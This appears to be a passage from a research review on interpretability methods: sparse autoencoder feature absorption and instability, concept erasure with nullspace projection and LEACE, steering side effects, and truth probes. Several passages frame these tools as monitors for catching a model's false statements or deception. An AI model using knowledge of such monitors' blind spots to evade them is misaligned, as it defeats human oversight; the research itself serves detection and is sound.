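Even if there is no single correct list of features, a direction can fail to serve a particular purpose. For example, a truth direction used to catch a model's false statements has to work on new topics, including those where falsehoods sound plausible.

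## Whether feature dictionaries recover real and repeatable units

Feature dictionaries could help decide between the four views, because researchers train them without specifying which features to find. If dictionaries of different sizes, trained from different starting points, contained the same latents, and the network used those latents, atomists would have good evidence for a single list of features. In practice, the dictionaries share only some of their latents. Some of the differences may reflect the network, but others result from how researchers train the dictionaries.

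### The training objective

A dictionary rebuilds each activation vector h as

ĥ = z_1·d_1 + z_2·d_2 + … + b

Here z_i is the strength of latent i, which is zero for most latents, d_i is its direction, and b is a constant vector. An encoder calculates the strengths by taking weighted sums of h and applying a ReLU or something similar. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to make the following as small as possible, averaged over many activations:

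‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·(z_1 + z_2 + …)

The squared length of h − ĥ is the reconstruction error, and the rest is a penalty on active latents, whose weight λ the researchers choose. They usually keep every direction at length one, since training could otherwise lower the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the strengths. Many newer dictionaries drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths for each activation (TopK).

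This objective doesn't refer to the network's own features. Researchers hope that an accurate and sparse description will use them, and sometimes it does. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations from four features at right angles to one another. A dictionary with four latents recovered all four features when they occurred independently, but failed to recover all of them when one occurred only together with another.

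### How one latent absorbs another

Suppose the parent feature is "starts with S" and the child feature is "is the word 'short'", so the child never occurs without the parent. Their directions, p and c, have length 1 and are at right angles, and each feature has strength 1 when present. The parent occurs alone in 20% of inputs and with the child in another 10%.

The obvious dictionary has one latent along p and another along c. Exactly one latent is active in 20% of inputs and both are active in 10%, so the average penalty, leaving out λ, is 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.4.

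Now move a share δ of the parent into the child's latent. Its direction becomes c + δ·p, and the encoder lowers the parent's latent by δ whenever the child is present. The reconstruction is still exact:

(1 − δ)·p + (c + δ·p) = p + c

But the penalty is now 0.2 + 0.1·(2 − δ), which falls to 0.3 at δ = 1. At that point the "starts with S" latent does not activate on "short", and the "short" latent represents the initial S instead. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption.

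The calculation lets the length of the child's direction exceed one. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this. The child's latent then needs a strength of √2, and the penalty is 0.2 + 0.1·√2, or about 0.34, which is still below 0.4. The paper also shows that TopK dictionaries have the same incentive, because using one latent instead of two frees a place for another latent.

This can happen even when features don't form a strict hierarchy. In another artificial test by Chanin and colleagues, the child feature occurred without the parent feature 5% of the time. The parent's latent had a strength of 1 when the parent was alone, but only 0.67 when both were present. Truth and plausibility could affect each other's latents in this way.

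### The S in "short"

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model, Gemma-2-2B. Each prompt listed words with their first letters and ended with a word whose first letter the model had to supply. They analysed the model's activations with Gemma Scope, a published set of dictionaries with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each.

In one dictionary for layer 3, latent 6510 seemed to stand for "starts with S". Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.81 out of 1. Yet it did not activate on "short", which a linear probe classified correctly and the model could spell. Latent 1085, which responds to "short" and "SHORT", activated instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it activated about five times as strongly on this word, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

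The researchers then set one latent at a time to zero and measured how far the score for the right letter fell relative to the average score for the wrong letters. Zeroing latent 1085 lowered this relative score by more than 6, while zeroing any other latent lowered it by less than 0.5. After they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085, zeroing the latent had no noticeable effect. The model was therefore relying on the S component inside the "short" latent.

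A case counted as absorption only if the probe was right, every latent for the letter was inactive, and one other latent had by far the largest effect. Even by this strict standard, absorption occurred in every dictionary tested, including ones for Qwen and Llama models. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries.

Someone who relied on a latent to detect deception would face the same risk, because the texts researchers use to label a latent can't show where it fails to respond.

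### Too many latents, or too few

In another Gemma dictionary, "starts with L" had two latents, one for capital letters and one for lowercase. This is called splitting, and it does little harm when the pieces are recognisable. But the training objective can also favour splitting a feature into meaningless pieces.

Suppose that a layer represents two features, and that its activations form two clusters, each scattered evenly along a short line. Only one latent may be active at a time. A dictionary with two latents can place one at the centre of each cluster, which leaves all the scatter as error. A dictionary with 1,000 latents can give each cluster 500, each covering a five-hundredth of the line. This makes the distances to the nearest latent 500 times smaller and the squared error about 250,000 times smaller, still with only one latent active at a time. The larger dictionary therefore scores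 much better on the training objective, even though the layer represents only two features. If the later layers don't use the scatter, the extra latents mark differences that have no effect on the network's output. If the later layers do use it, as Claude 3.5 Haiku uses its character count, the latents cover pieces of a curve.

Adding latents doesn't always help isolate a concept, either. A single ReLU latent can pick out a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates the concept's activations from all others. Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) that even a combination of latents that must all be active at once fails if other activations lie among the concept's. This is a particular problem for hierarchies. If the activations for "short" lay among those for other S words, no such combination could pick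 out "S words other than 'short'".

A dictionary can also have too few latents to represent every feature, a case studied in *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025). If two features are correlated and only the first has a latent, that latent may lean towards the second, because reproducing part of the second feature lowers the average error. The difference in means for truth leaned towards plausibility for a similar reason. In one test, the second feature was present in 20% of inputs that had the first and 10% of those that didn't. The latent leaned towards the second feature when the penalty was weak but not when it was strong, and a dictionary with enough latents recovered both features.

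A larger dictionary and a stronger penalty reduce hedging, but in Gemma, larger and sparser dictionaries had more absorption. Researchers may not be able to avoid both hedging and absorption just by choosing the right size and penalty.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

If dictionaries found the network's basic features, dictionaries above a certain size should stop finding new ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compares eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents. The paper defines a set of units as canonical if it is unique, complete and impossible to break down further.

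One way to test a dictionary's completeness is to add latents from a larger dictionary to it. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the smallest. Adding latents like these usually improved the smaller dictionary's reconstructions, and adding all of them lowered its error by almost 10%. One responded to the phrase "make sure" and had no close match in the smaller dictionary. The smaller dictionary was therefore missing information, not just describing it more coarsely.

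Adding the other latents usually made reconstruction worse, because the dictionary then represented the same information twice. These latents worked only as replacements for the ones they resembled. Some resembled several smaller latents. For example, a latent for blue squares would resemble both a latent for "blue" and a latent for "square".

To test whether latents have parts, the researchers trained a second dictionary on the 49,152 latent directions of a large one. The second dictionary had 2,304 entries and described each direction with about four of them. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only the descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time.

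The second dictionary explained 55% of the variance in the directions. Four of 2,304 random directions would explain well under a tenth of the variance in random vectors in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, so the parts it found are unlikely to be due to chance. But they don't show that the model lacks a basic feature for Einstein. Absorption would produce the same result, because a child feature's latent includes the directions of its parent features, and the Einstein feature has many parents. In the calculation above, the fully absorbed "short" latent is half "starts with S" by squared length, although "short" has its own direction. Some of the unexplained 45% might be specific to Einstein.

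Leask and colleagues found much better agreement between dictionaries of the same size, where 94% of latents had a counterpart with a similarity above 0.7. They advise researchers to try several sizes and use whichever suits the task, which a pluralist would also recommend. But they are uncertain whether canonical units exist and suggest looking for them with other methods.

### Ninety-six dictionaries of the same layer

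A much larger study of repeatability gives a less favourable figure. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries on the same GPT-2 activations, in the same order, changing only the random starting values. They counted two latents from different dictionaries as a match if their similarity was at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if it had a match in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and unstable if it had one in at most 5%. About half of the latents were stable, and a tenth were unstable.

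Agreement varied greatly with the type of dictionary. This may explain why Leask and colleagues found higher agreement, since they trained their dictionaries with a penalty instead of TopK. The JumpReLU dictionaries in the table learn a separate activation threshold for each latent.

| Type of dictionary | Average number of active latents | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
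|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The unstable latents matter less than their number suggests. They are active less than half as often as stable ones, and many respond to fragments of words. Removing stable latents damaged the reconstructions and the model's predictions more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The researchers also trained dictionaries on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Few latents in those dictionaries were stable, although many still received convincing automatic descriptions. Stability is therefore a better sign of structure in the network than a convincing description is.

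But two latents with a cosine similarity of 0.7 can be about 45 degrees apart. By that standard, the concept vectors for warmth and empathy, which are 19 degrees apart in Qwen, would count as the same latent. Unrelated directions are almost never within 45 degrees of each other in 768 dimensions, so the matches aren't due to chance, but they don't show that the matched latents have the same meaning. When the researchers required closer matches, fewer latents were stable.

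The main dimensions that the unstable latents occupy in one dictionary account for the unstable latents of another almost as well. To show how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial activations from 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 crowded into a single plane. Dictionaries recovered the other 80 features almost perfectly every time. Latents for the crowded features reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, even though the dictionaries repeatedly found the plane containing those features.

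This seems to support the view that the unit is a group of features, since the plane is repeatable even though the directions inside it aren't. However, GPT-2's unstable latents spread over about 60% of the layer's dimensions, which is far too many for one small group. They might belong to many small groups, but the experiment doesn't separate such groups. Atomists can also reply that the 20 features in the artificial example were real and separate, even though the dictionaries couldn't identify them.

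### What random directions can do

Latents can be repeatable without matching real features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time. They gave the dictionaries the correct number of latents and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of dictionary explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK dictionary recovered 43% of the features, and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The features were independent, so correlations between them can't explain the failures.

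In an artificial test where every feature was equally common, the TopK dictionary recovered 99.9% of the features, while the other three types recovered almost none. But on GPT-2, TopK was the least stable type, so the type that recovers the most features in an artificial test isn't necessarily the most repeatable on a real network.

Nobody knows the correct features of a real network, so researchers judge dictionaries by indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether a dictionary needs learned directions to score well. For Gemma-2-2B, they trained some dictionaries normally, froze the directions of others at random values, and let the directions of a third group move only slightly from random starting values. Interpretability scores measure how well a written description predicts when a latent is active. Editing scores measure whether changing latents can alter one fact without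 altering related ones, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it says people speak there. The dictionaries whose directions could move only slightly scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.73 on editing, compared with 0.72.

"Slightly" understates how far the directions could move. Their similarity to the starting point could fall to 0.8, an angle of 37 degrees. A direction that has moved that far can have a similarity of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to its starting point, compared with about 0.02 by chance in this layer. These dictionaries could therefore learn a lot. Completely frozen directions did worse. They explained 58% of the variance in one comparison, compared with 85% for normal training, and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing, compared with 0.72 to 0.74.

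Completely frozen dictionaries sometimes did as well as trained ones when researchers looked for the single latent that best detected a concept, such as a topic or a profession. With 73,728 latents, at least one will track almost any given concept by chance. Finding a latent that tracks truth is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary has found the network's truth feature. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment on dictionaries.

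A latent can closely match a known feature and still not activate when that feature is present. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a dictionary on a small artificial network whose 22 features were known. Each feature had a latent with a similarity to it of at least 0.9, ignoring sign. But two of these latents, with similarities above 0.999, were never active in 500 inputs that contained their feature.

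In both cases, the network had represented two features as opposite directions along one line, and the dictionary had learned a single latent for that line. The latent responded to one feature but not the other. A score that took the sign into account would have caught both errors, so they are partly due to the choice of score. Setting the latent to a negative value could still produce the second feature, so a latent can be useless for detecting a feature and still work for steering. In a published GPT-2 dictionary, Bal found matching latents for only 7 of 83 concepts, and one of the seven was never active when it should have been. Seven matches are too few to estimate how common the problem is.

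### Repairing the dictionaries

Atomists can reply that all this shows faults in the tool. Absorption is an especially clear case, since it happens even when the features are at right angles and each has a fixed direction. "Starts with S, except 'short'" describes a latent, and nothing in the calculation suggests that the network's own feature has that exception. In Gemma, the linear probe classified "short" as an S word, which suggests that the model represents its first letter much like that of other S words.

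Researchers have tried several repairs, including the Matryoshka dictionary, whose smallest group of latents must also reconstruct the input by itself. If "starts with S" is in that group and "short" isn't, the group can't use "short" to represent the initial S. This reduces absorption, but according to Jin and colleagues it makes the reconstructions less accurate.

*C2R* instead treats each latent's strengths across a whole batch of inputs as a vector, and adds the lengths of these vectors for two latents with similar directions. In the worked example with N inputs, the sum is about 0.86·√N without absorption and 0.89·√N with full absorption. The smaller sum is favoured, so this reverses the original preference. However, moving only 40% of the parent gives 0.83·√N, so the sum alone would still favour partial absorption here. The method also multiplies the sum by the squared similarity of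 the two directions, which is zero when parent and child are at right angles. Jin and colleagues report less splitting and absorption with no loss of accuracy.

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the dictionary. A child latent can be active only if its parent is, so a child can't completely suppress its parent, although the parent could still be weaker than it should be. Training also requires the higher levels of the tree to reconstruct the network's activation without the lower ones. Its dictionaries did about as well as Matryoshka dictionaries, or better, on absorption and splitting.

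Cao and colleagues also found that occurring together isn't enough to make one latent the parent of another. One latent in their dictionary responded to words about time, such as "today" and "morning", but was also weakly active on "Republican" and "Democrat", so a latent for political words looked like its child. They therefore require the parent's direction to be similar to that of a probe trained to detect the child, in addition to the two occurring together.

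A repair of this kind assumes part of the answer, because a dictionary that has to arrange its latents in a tree will do so whether or not the network's features form a hierarchy. And if absorption is a flaw in the tool, so that dictionaries can't provide evidence against atomism, then a neat list of latents isn't strong evidence for it either.

### Tests that could settle the matter

Training dictionaries from more random starting points won't rule out absorption, because it comes from the objective and the data, which every run shares. A latent for "starts with S, except 'short'" could reappear in all 96 dictionaries. Researchers also need to change the dictionary's training data while keeping the network fixed. For example, they could remove every text containing "short", then check whether the dictionary's "starts with S" latent is active on that word. The dictionary would have had no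 reason to learn the exception, so the latent should be active if the network uses the same feature for all S words. For features that tend to occur together but don't always, such as truth and plausibility, researchers could vary the correlation in the data and see which latents stay the same.

They could then combine this with changes to the dictionary's size, objective and starting point. If atomists are right, better methods should find more latents that persist through all these changes, respond whenever their feature is present, and predict the effects of interventions better than random directions do. If small subspaces persist but the directions inside them keep changing, the unit is more likely to be a group. Pluralists would have the strongest case if two objectives each produced repeatable latents that predicted the effects of interventions equally well, but the two sets of latents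 didn't match.

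## Whether one feature can be changed while its associates stay fixed

Even if researchers find exactly the right direction for truth, they might be unable to change truth without also changing plausibility. This depends partly on whether they set the feature to a new value or erase it, which means removing all information about it from the activations. Much of the early work aimed at erasure, because researchers wanted to keep software from using properties like gender in decisions such as hiring.

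### Removing one direction after another

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, erase a property by iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property, and scale its weight vector w to length one.
2. Replace every activation vector x with x − (w·x)·w, which sets its position along w to zero.
3. Train a new probe on the edited vectors. If it does better than always guessing the most common label, go back to step 2.

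"Null It Out" describes a method that repeatedly trains a linear classifier to predict a feature, then removes the direction the classifier relies on. The paper reports a test on GloVe, an early set of word vectors, with words labelled male or female by their position along the direction from "she" to "he". A linear classifier could initially tell the two groups apart every time. After 35 rounds of removal, a linear classifier's accuracy was 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%.

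Occupations also stayed close to many of their old neighbours. The researchers compared how far each occupation had originally leaned towards one gender with how many of its 100 nearest neighbours had leaned that way. The correlation fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. For example, "chemist" may still be close to other scientific occupations that used to lean male.

Nullspace projection removes more than gender from word vectors. The gender labels came from a single direction, yet after the researchers removed ten hand-picked directions, including "he" minus "she", a linear classifier still predicted the labels correctly 80.7% of the time. It must have relied on other properties that accompany gender in the vectors. Further rounds of projection remove those properties too, possibly including occupation.

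### Erasing a property in one step

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection that removes the difference in means makes gender about as hard for a linear classifier to recover as 35 rounds of nullspace projection do. The single projection also disturbs the nearest neighbours of other words less.

*LEACE* (2023) works out the smallest edit that achieves this. Its formula is

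r(x) = x − W⁺·P·W·(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. The matrix W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction and no two coordinates correlate. P keeps only the part that correlates with the property, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. If the property is a single number, this simplifies to

r(x) = x − c·(v·(x − μ)) / (v·c)

where c lists the covariance of each coordinate with the property, and v is c multiplied by the inverse of the covariance matrix. For a yes-or-no property, c points along the difference in means and v is the least-squares probe. In the terms of Pahde and colleagues, LEACE reads the property with the filter and removes it along the pattern. Nullspace projection uses the filter for both.

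LEACE edits activations so that their average is the same whether a yes-or-no property is true or false. The LEACE paper proves that these averages are equal if and only if no linear classifier can predict the property better than a constant guess, as scored by any convex loss. Convex losses include the usual ones for training probes, but not the error rate. Of all edits of the form Ax + b that make the averages equal, LEACE changes the activations least in mean squared distance. Many researchers instead project out a steering vector. According to *MidSteer* (2026), the two edits are the same if the activations average zero and have variance one in every direction.

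### The cost of a correlation of 0.8

Suppose that the activation vector is (a, b), where a and b average zero, have variance one and correlate at 0.8. Each has its own coordinate, so their directions are at right angles. To erase a, LEACE uses c = (1, 0.8) and v = (1, 0), which gives

r(a, b) = (0, b − 0.8a)

The variance of b − 0.8a is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so only 36% of the variance of b remains. Leaving b unchanged would not work, because b alone predicts 64% of the variance of a.

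No linear method can avoid this loss, because every weighted sum of a and b that is uncorrelated with a is a multiple of b − 0.8a. SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE, preserves the covariance between the activations and a second property. If that property is b, SPLINCE turns the second coordinate into (b − 0.8a)/0.36, which restores its covariance with b, but its correlation with b is still only 0.6. Nullspace projection leaves nothing, because its first round removes a and its second removes b, which predicts a.

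When features are correlated in the data, erasing one must also remove some of the other, even if their directions don't overlap. For a correlation of ρ, the share of the other feature that remains is 1 − ρ², which is 75% at a correlation of 0.5 and under 10% at 0.95. Erasing many properties at once can remove even more. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) gives an example in which LEACE has to erase as many independent quantities as the activations have dimensions, so it deletes everything, even though some of the covariances are small.

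Accepting this tradeoff doesn't guarantee that the information is gone. If a and b follow a joint normal distribution, b − 0.8a contains no information about a. But if they only take the values +1 and −1, like truth and plausibility in the first example of a leaning direction, then b − 0.8a is 0.2 or −1.8 for true statements and −0.2 or 1.8 for false ones. Both groups average zero, so a logistic or least-squares probe learns nothing. Yet guessing "true" whenever the number is positive is right nine times in ten, and a nonlinear probe can recover truth perfectly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) warns that nonlinear classifiers may still recover a property after LEACE, and that a linear score may still rank examples better than chance.

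A researcher can still change a from +1 to −1 without changing b. If b is +1, the resulting combination is rare but not new to the model, since it occurs in 5% of the model's inputs. The loss comes from requiring that nothing that remains can be used to predict a.

### What erasure costs in practice

Ravfogel and colleagues measured this loss with tweets. They trained a network to predict whether a tweet was happy or sad, then erased the information about whether it was in African American or Standard American English. Each dialect made up half of the data, but they varied each dialect's share of the happy tweets. The gap in the table is the difference between the dialects in how often the classifier recognises a sentiment.

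| African American English among happy tweets | Correlation of dialect and sentiment | Accuracy before and after erasure | Gap before and after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.76, 0.75 | 0.19, 0.16 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.78, 0.74 | 0.29, 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 0.81, 0.66 | 0.38, 0.24 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.84, 0.67 | 0.45, 0.15 |

Some of the drop in accuracy is expected, because the original classifier had used dialect as a clue to sentiment. But a classifier that ignored dialect should still score about 0.76, the score when dialect and sentiment are uncorrelated. The scores of 0.66 and 0.67 suggest that erasure also removed information about sentiment.

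LEACE did less damage on short biographies labelled by gender and occupation. Erasing gender from the activations of BERT, an early language model, lowered the accuracy of occupation predictions from 79.3% to 77.3% and reduced the gap between men and women from 0.198 to 0.084. But the gap rose to 0.158 when the researchers refitted the occupation classifier to the edited activations, possibly because LEACE equalises the average activations for men and women over the whole dataset, but not within occupations such as nursing or surgery.

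The choice of eraser can also change what researchers conclude about a model. They can study where BERT uses parts of speech by erasing that information at one layer and measuring how much its predictions worsen. Twenty rounds of nullspace projection removed 360 dimensions and worsened predictions most at layer 6, while LEACE removed 17 dimensions and had its largest effect at layer 11. The nullspace projection result probably reflects the loss of everything else in those 360 dimensions. LEACE's result could also partly reflect the loss of features associated with parts of speech, for the same reason that b lost 64% of its variance.

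### Neckties and moustaches

Researchers who want to change a feature rather than erase it first need a direction that doesn't also point partly towards the features associated with it. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) studied this using CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes. The directions for "beard" and "necktie" are similar because both are common in pictures of men. When the researchers steered an image generator towards "necktie", it sometimes added a moustache and glasses too.

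Correlation alone can produce very similar directions. If two features have directions at right angles and a correlation of 0.8, their differences in means point along w_a + 0.8·w_b and w_b + 0.8·w_a, which are only 13 degrees apart.

Erogullari and colleagues add a penalty that pushes the estimated directions towards right angles with each other. The new directions detected their attributes almost as well as the originals, and steering towards "necktie" added a tie while changing the face less. They also put a timestamp on 40% of the photographs of blond people and almost none of the others, so that a classifier learned to use it. A white box often appeared with the timestamp. Subtracting the original timestamp direction made the classifier much less accurate on ordinary photographs, while subtracting the new one worked well on photographs with and without timestamps.

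The penalty assumes that the network's directions are perpendicular. In the 13-degree example they are, and the nearest perpendicular pair is w_a and w_b. If the features were uncorrelated but their directions were 60 degrees apart, the same correction would move each estimated direction 15 degrees away from the true one. A researcher can't tell which case applies from the angle between two estimated directions.

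Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, analyze correlated concepts together instead of finding a direction for each separately. ICON divides a layer's variance among a list of concepts and a remainder that none of them explains. In the (a, b) example, 36% of each feature's variance is its own and 64% is shared. The researchers acknowledge that the data don't determine which concept should get the shared part, so they adopt a rule that assigns it to the concept with the strongest link to the layer.

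The rule prevents many false positives. The researchers tested a skin cancer classifier on images in which a microscope artefact, absent from its training data, correlated with melanoma at up to 0.94. ICON gave the artefact less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers, compared with up to 12% for linear probes. But if a network used two correlated concepts, the rule would understate the importance of the weaker one. ICON also relies only on observation, so someone still has to intervene on the network to check its results.

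### Moving Paris to Asia

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an intervention can change one attribute of an entity without changing its others. Suppose someone claims to have found the part of Llama 2 7B's activations that represents a city's continent. The researchers run the model on a text about Tokyo, copy that part, and paste it in while the model processes "Paris". If the claim is right, the model should complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia" but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

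RAVEL averages a Cause score, the proportion of cases in which the target attribute changes as intended, and an Iso score, the proportion in which the other attributes stay the same. Copying either the whole activation or none of it would score about 0.5, because each would achieve only one of these goals. The dataset covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with at least four attributes. The researchers trained the most successful method both to change the target attribute and to preserve the others. Methods that only look for a readable attribute are not designed to preserve the others.

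A direction that appears to track only one property can still change others when used for steering. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known values for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They controlled how strongly these properties correlated in the data used to train probes and dictionaries. Most dictionary latents tracked only one property, and probes identified the properties consistently up to correlations of about 0.5. But steering with the best latent for a property often changed several properties.

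The latents hardly interacted: steering with two of them at once had close to the sum of their separate effects. This doesn't show that either latent is selective. If one latent raises sentiment by two units and formality by one, and another raises sentiment by one and formality by two, their effects can add up exactly even though each latent changes both properties.

### The small part that changes the answer

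Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* suggests that much of a concept vector may be irrelevant to the behaviour researchers want to change. It introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which gives every token in the model's vocabulary a direction. On average over a thousand prompts, moving an activation along the direction for "rugby" makes the model more likely to say "rugby", now or later in the text.

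The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. For each concept, they built a vector by taking the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about" that concept and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into a combination of 16 J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variance.

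They then swapped the concept the model had chosen for another, using one part of the vectors at a time and keeping every change the same size. Swapping the J-lens part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder and 88% for pure J-lens directions.

Scaling the two parts to equal size somewhat favours the J-lens part, which had to be lengthened about fourfold while the remainder hardly changed. But in a related experiment, the remainder had little effect even at several times the strength. A more serious limitation is that the researchers chose J-lens directions for their effect on what the model says, then tested that same effect. The other 93% may matter for something else. If so, steering with the whole vector to change an answer also changes things the answer doesn't depend on.

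The small effect of the remainder fell from 5% to zero when the researchers held the relevant J-lens positions at their original values in every layer. Later layers had apparently been computing the concept from the remainder and writing it back into the J-lens part.

### Purer steering vectors

Most steering experiments, including those of Scherbakov and colleagues, don't test for changes in associated features. Researchers who have looked for such changes have found unexpected ones. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which steering with a feature for awareness of gender bias made age bias worse.

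They address this by splitting a difference-in-means vector into parts. They match each activation from the positive examples with the most similar one from the negative examples, subtract, and train a small feature dictionary on the differences. They then steer the model with each resulting direction and have language-model judges describe what changes. In one test, a vector for unsafe text included components related to refusal, and removing these changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. The directions also had distinguishable effects, though partly because the judges discard directions that seem to duplicate one another.

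A purer steering vector can still be unreliable. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about behaviour and personality. Steering that works on average can still have no effect, or the opposite effect, on some questions. Steering was more reliable when the differences between the paired training examples pointed in similar directions, and when the positive and negative examples were well separated along the steering vector. Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

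How well steering works also depends on the layer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* applies the model's final step to earlier layers and counts how often this already gives the right answer. Across 24 pairs of answer types in five models, the best score at any layer correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with how well steering worked. The paper also measures side effects by how much steering changes predictions on 50 unrelated prompts. This can detect general damage, but a truth vector that partly tracks plausibility would do most of its harm on related prompts.

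### When a side effect is correct

Some side effects may reflect real dependence between concepts. If a researcher changes the country a model assigns to Paris to Japan, the continent should also change to Asia. RAVEL would count the change in continent as a failure of isolation, although placing Paris in both Japan and Europe would be inconsistent. Huang and colleagues accept that two attributes may not be fully separable in a model, and consider this informative about how the model organises its knowledge.

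Atomists and holists can both accept this reply. Atomists will say that "in Japan" has its own meaning, from which the model then infers "in Asia", while holists will say that this inference is part of what "in Japan" means. Neither explanation helps much with the moustache, because wearing a necktie doesn't imply having a moustache. But an image generator trained on celebrity photographs might have learned to associate the two, in which case even a perfect necktie direction would sometimes add a moustache.

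Researchers could separate these explanations by holding the associated feature fixed, much as the J-lens experiment did. Suppose that steering towards truth also makes a model rate statements as more plausible, and that researchers have identified a direction for plausibility. If holding the activation's position along that direction fixed at the steered layer removes the side effect, the steering vector itself pointed partly towards plausibility. If the side effect disappears only when the position is also held fixed in later layers, the model was computing plausibility from truth. If it remains even then, either the later layers use truth directly to rate plausibility, or the identified direction is wrong.

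A second experiment would show where the dependence comes from. Mueller and colleagues varied the correlations in the data for their probes and dictionaries but did not change the language models. Researchers could train small language models on texts in which two properties correlate at 0, 0.5 or 0.9, then find steering vectors for each model, first with balanced examples and then with correlated ones. If the side effects depend only on the examples, vectors found with balanced examples should remove them, as atomists expect. If the side effects persist with balanced examples and depend on the model's training texts, the model has learned to connect the two properties. Holists would then need to show that such connections extend to many features, because connections among only a few would fit the view that small groups are the units.

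## Whether a truth probe finds truth or something that accompanies it

Tests for side effects assume that researchers already know which property their direction tracks. This is hard to establish for truth, because true statements also tend to be plausible, and models tend to choose them when answering questions. To find out what a truth probe detects, researchers have to test it on cases where these properties differ, such as true statements that are implausible or false statements that the model would choose.

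### Probes that failed on "not"

In early work, Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network to classify statements as true or false from a language model's activations. Burns and colleagues wanted a probe that needed no labels. They paired each statement x⁺ with its negation x⁻, and trained a probe p, which gives each statement a probability of being true, to minimise

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

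The first part is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second is zero when either probability is zero. Truth meets both conditions, but so does any other property that exactly one statement in each pair has, such as agreeing with what most people think.

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested both methods and found that they failed to generalise in very basic ways, including from plain statements to statements containing "not". *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) quotes Marks and Tegmark as responding that such probes may have found "not truth, but other features that correlate with truth".

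Marks and Tegmark trained their probes on plain and negated statements together. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks whether wording alone could explain their results, using a classifier that uses only short sequences from the text. The classifier did little better than chance on most of their datasets. When it was trained on plain and negated statements about cities and tested on negated statements about Spanish translations, its accuracy was 0.50. On the same test, Marks and Tegmark's probes had scored 0.96 with LLaMA-2 13B and 0.99 with LLaMA-2 70B.

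Number comparisons give weaker evidence that the probe finds truth. A wording classifier trained on statements that one number is larger than another got every "smaller than" statement wrong, presumably because it had learned to label a statement true when the larger number comes first. The probe for the 13-billion-parameter model was right 7% of the time, so it may have relied on a similar cue. The probe for the larger model was right 55% of the time.

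Bürger and colleagues offered an explanation for the failures on negation. In *Truth is universal*, they report a classifier that identifies simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy and more complex lies with 95%. It treats the average activation for a group of statements as

h = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. The direction t_G represents general truth, and t_P is usually called the polarity direction. That name is a little misleading, because t_P shows whether the claim would be true without the "not". The product τ·p is +1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", because the second statement is both false and negated.

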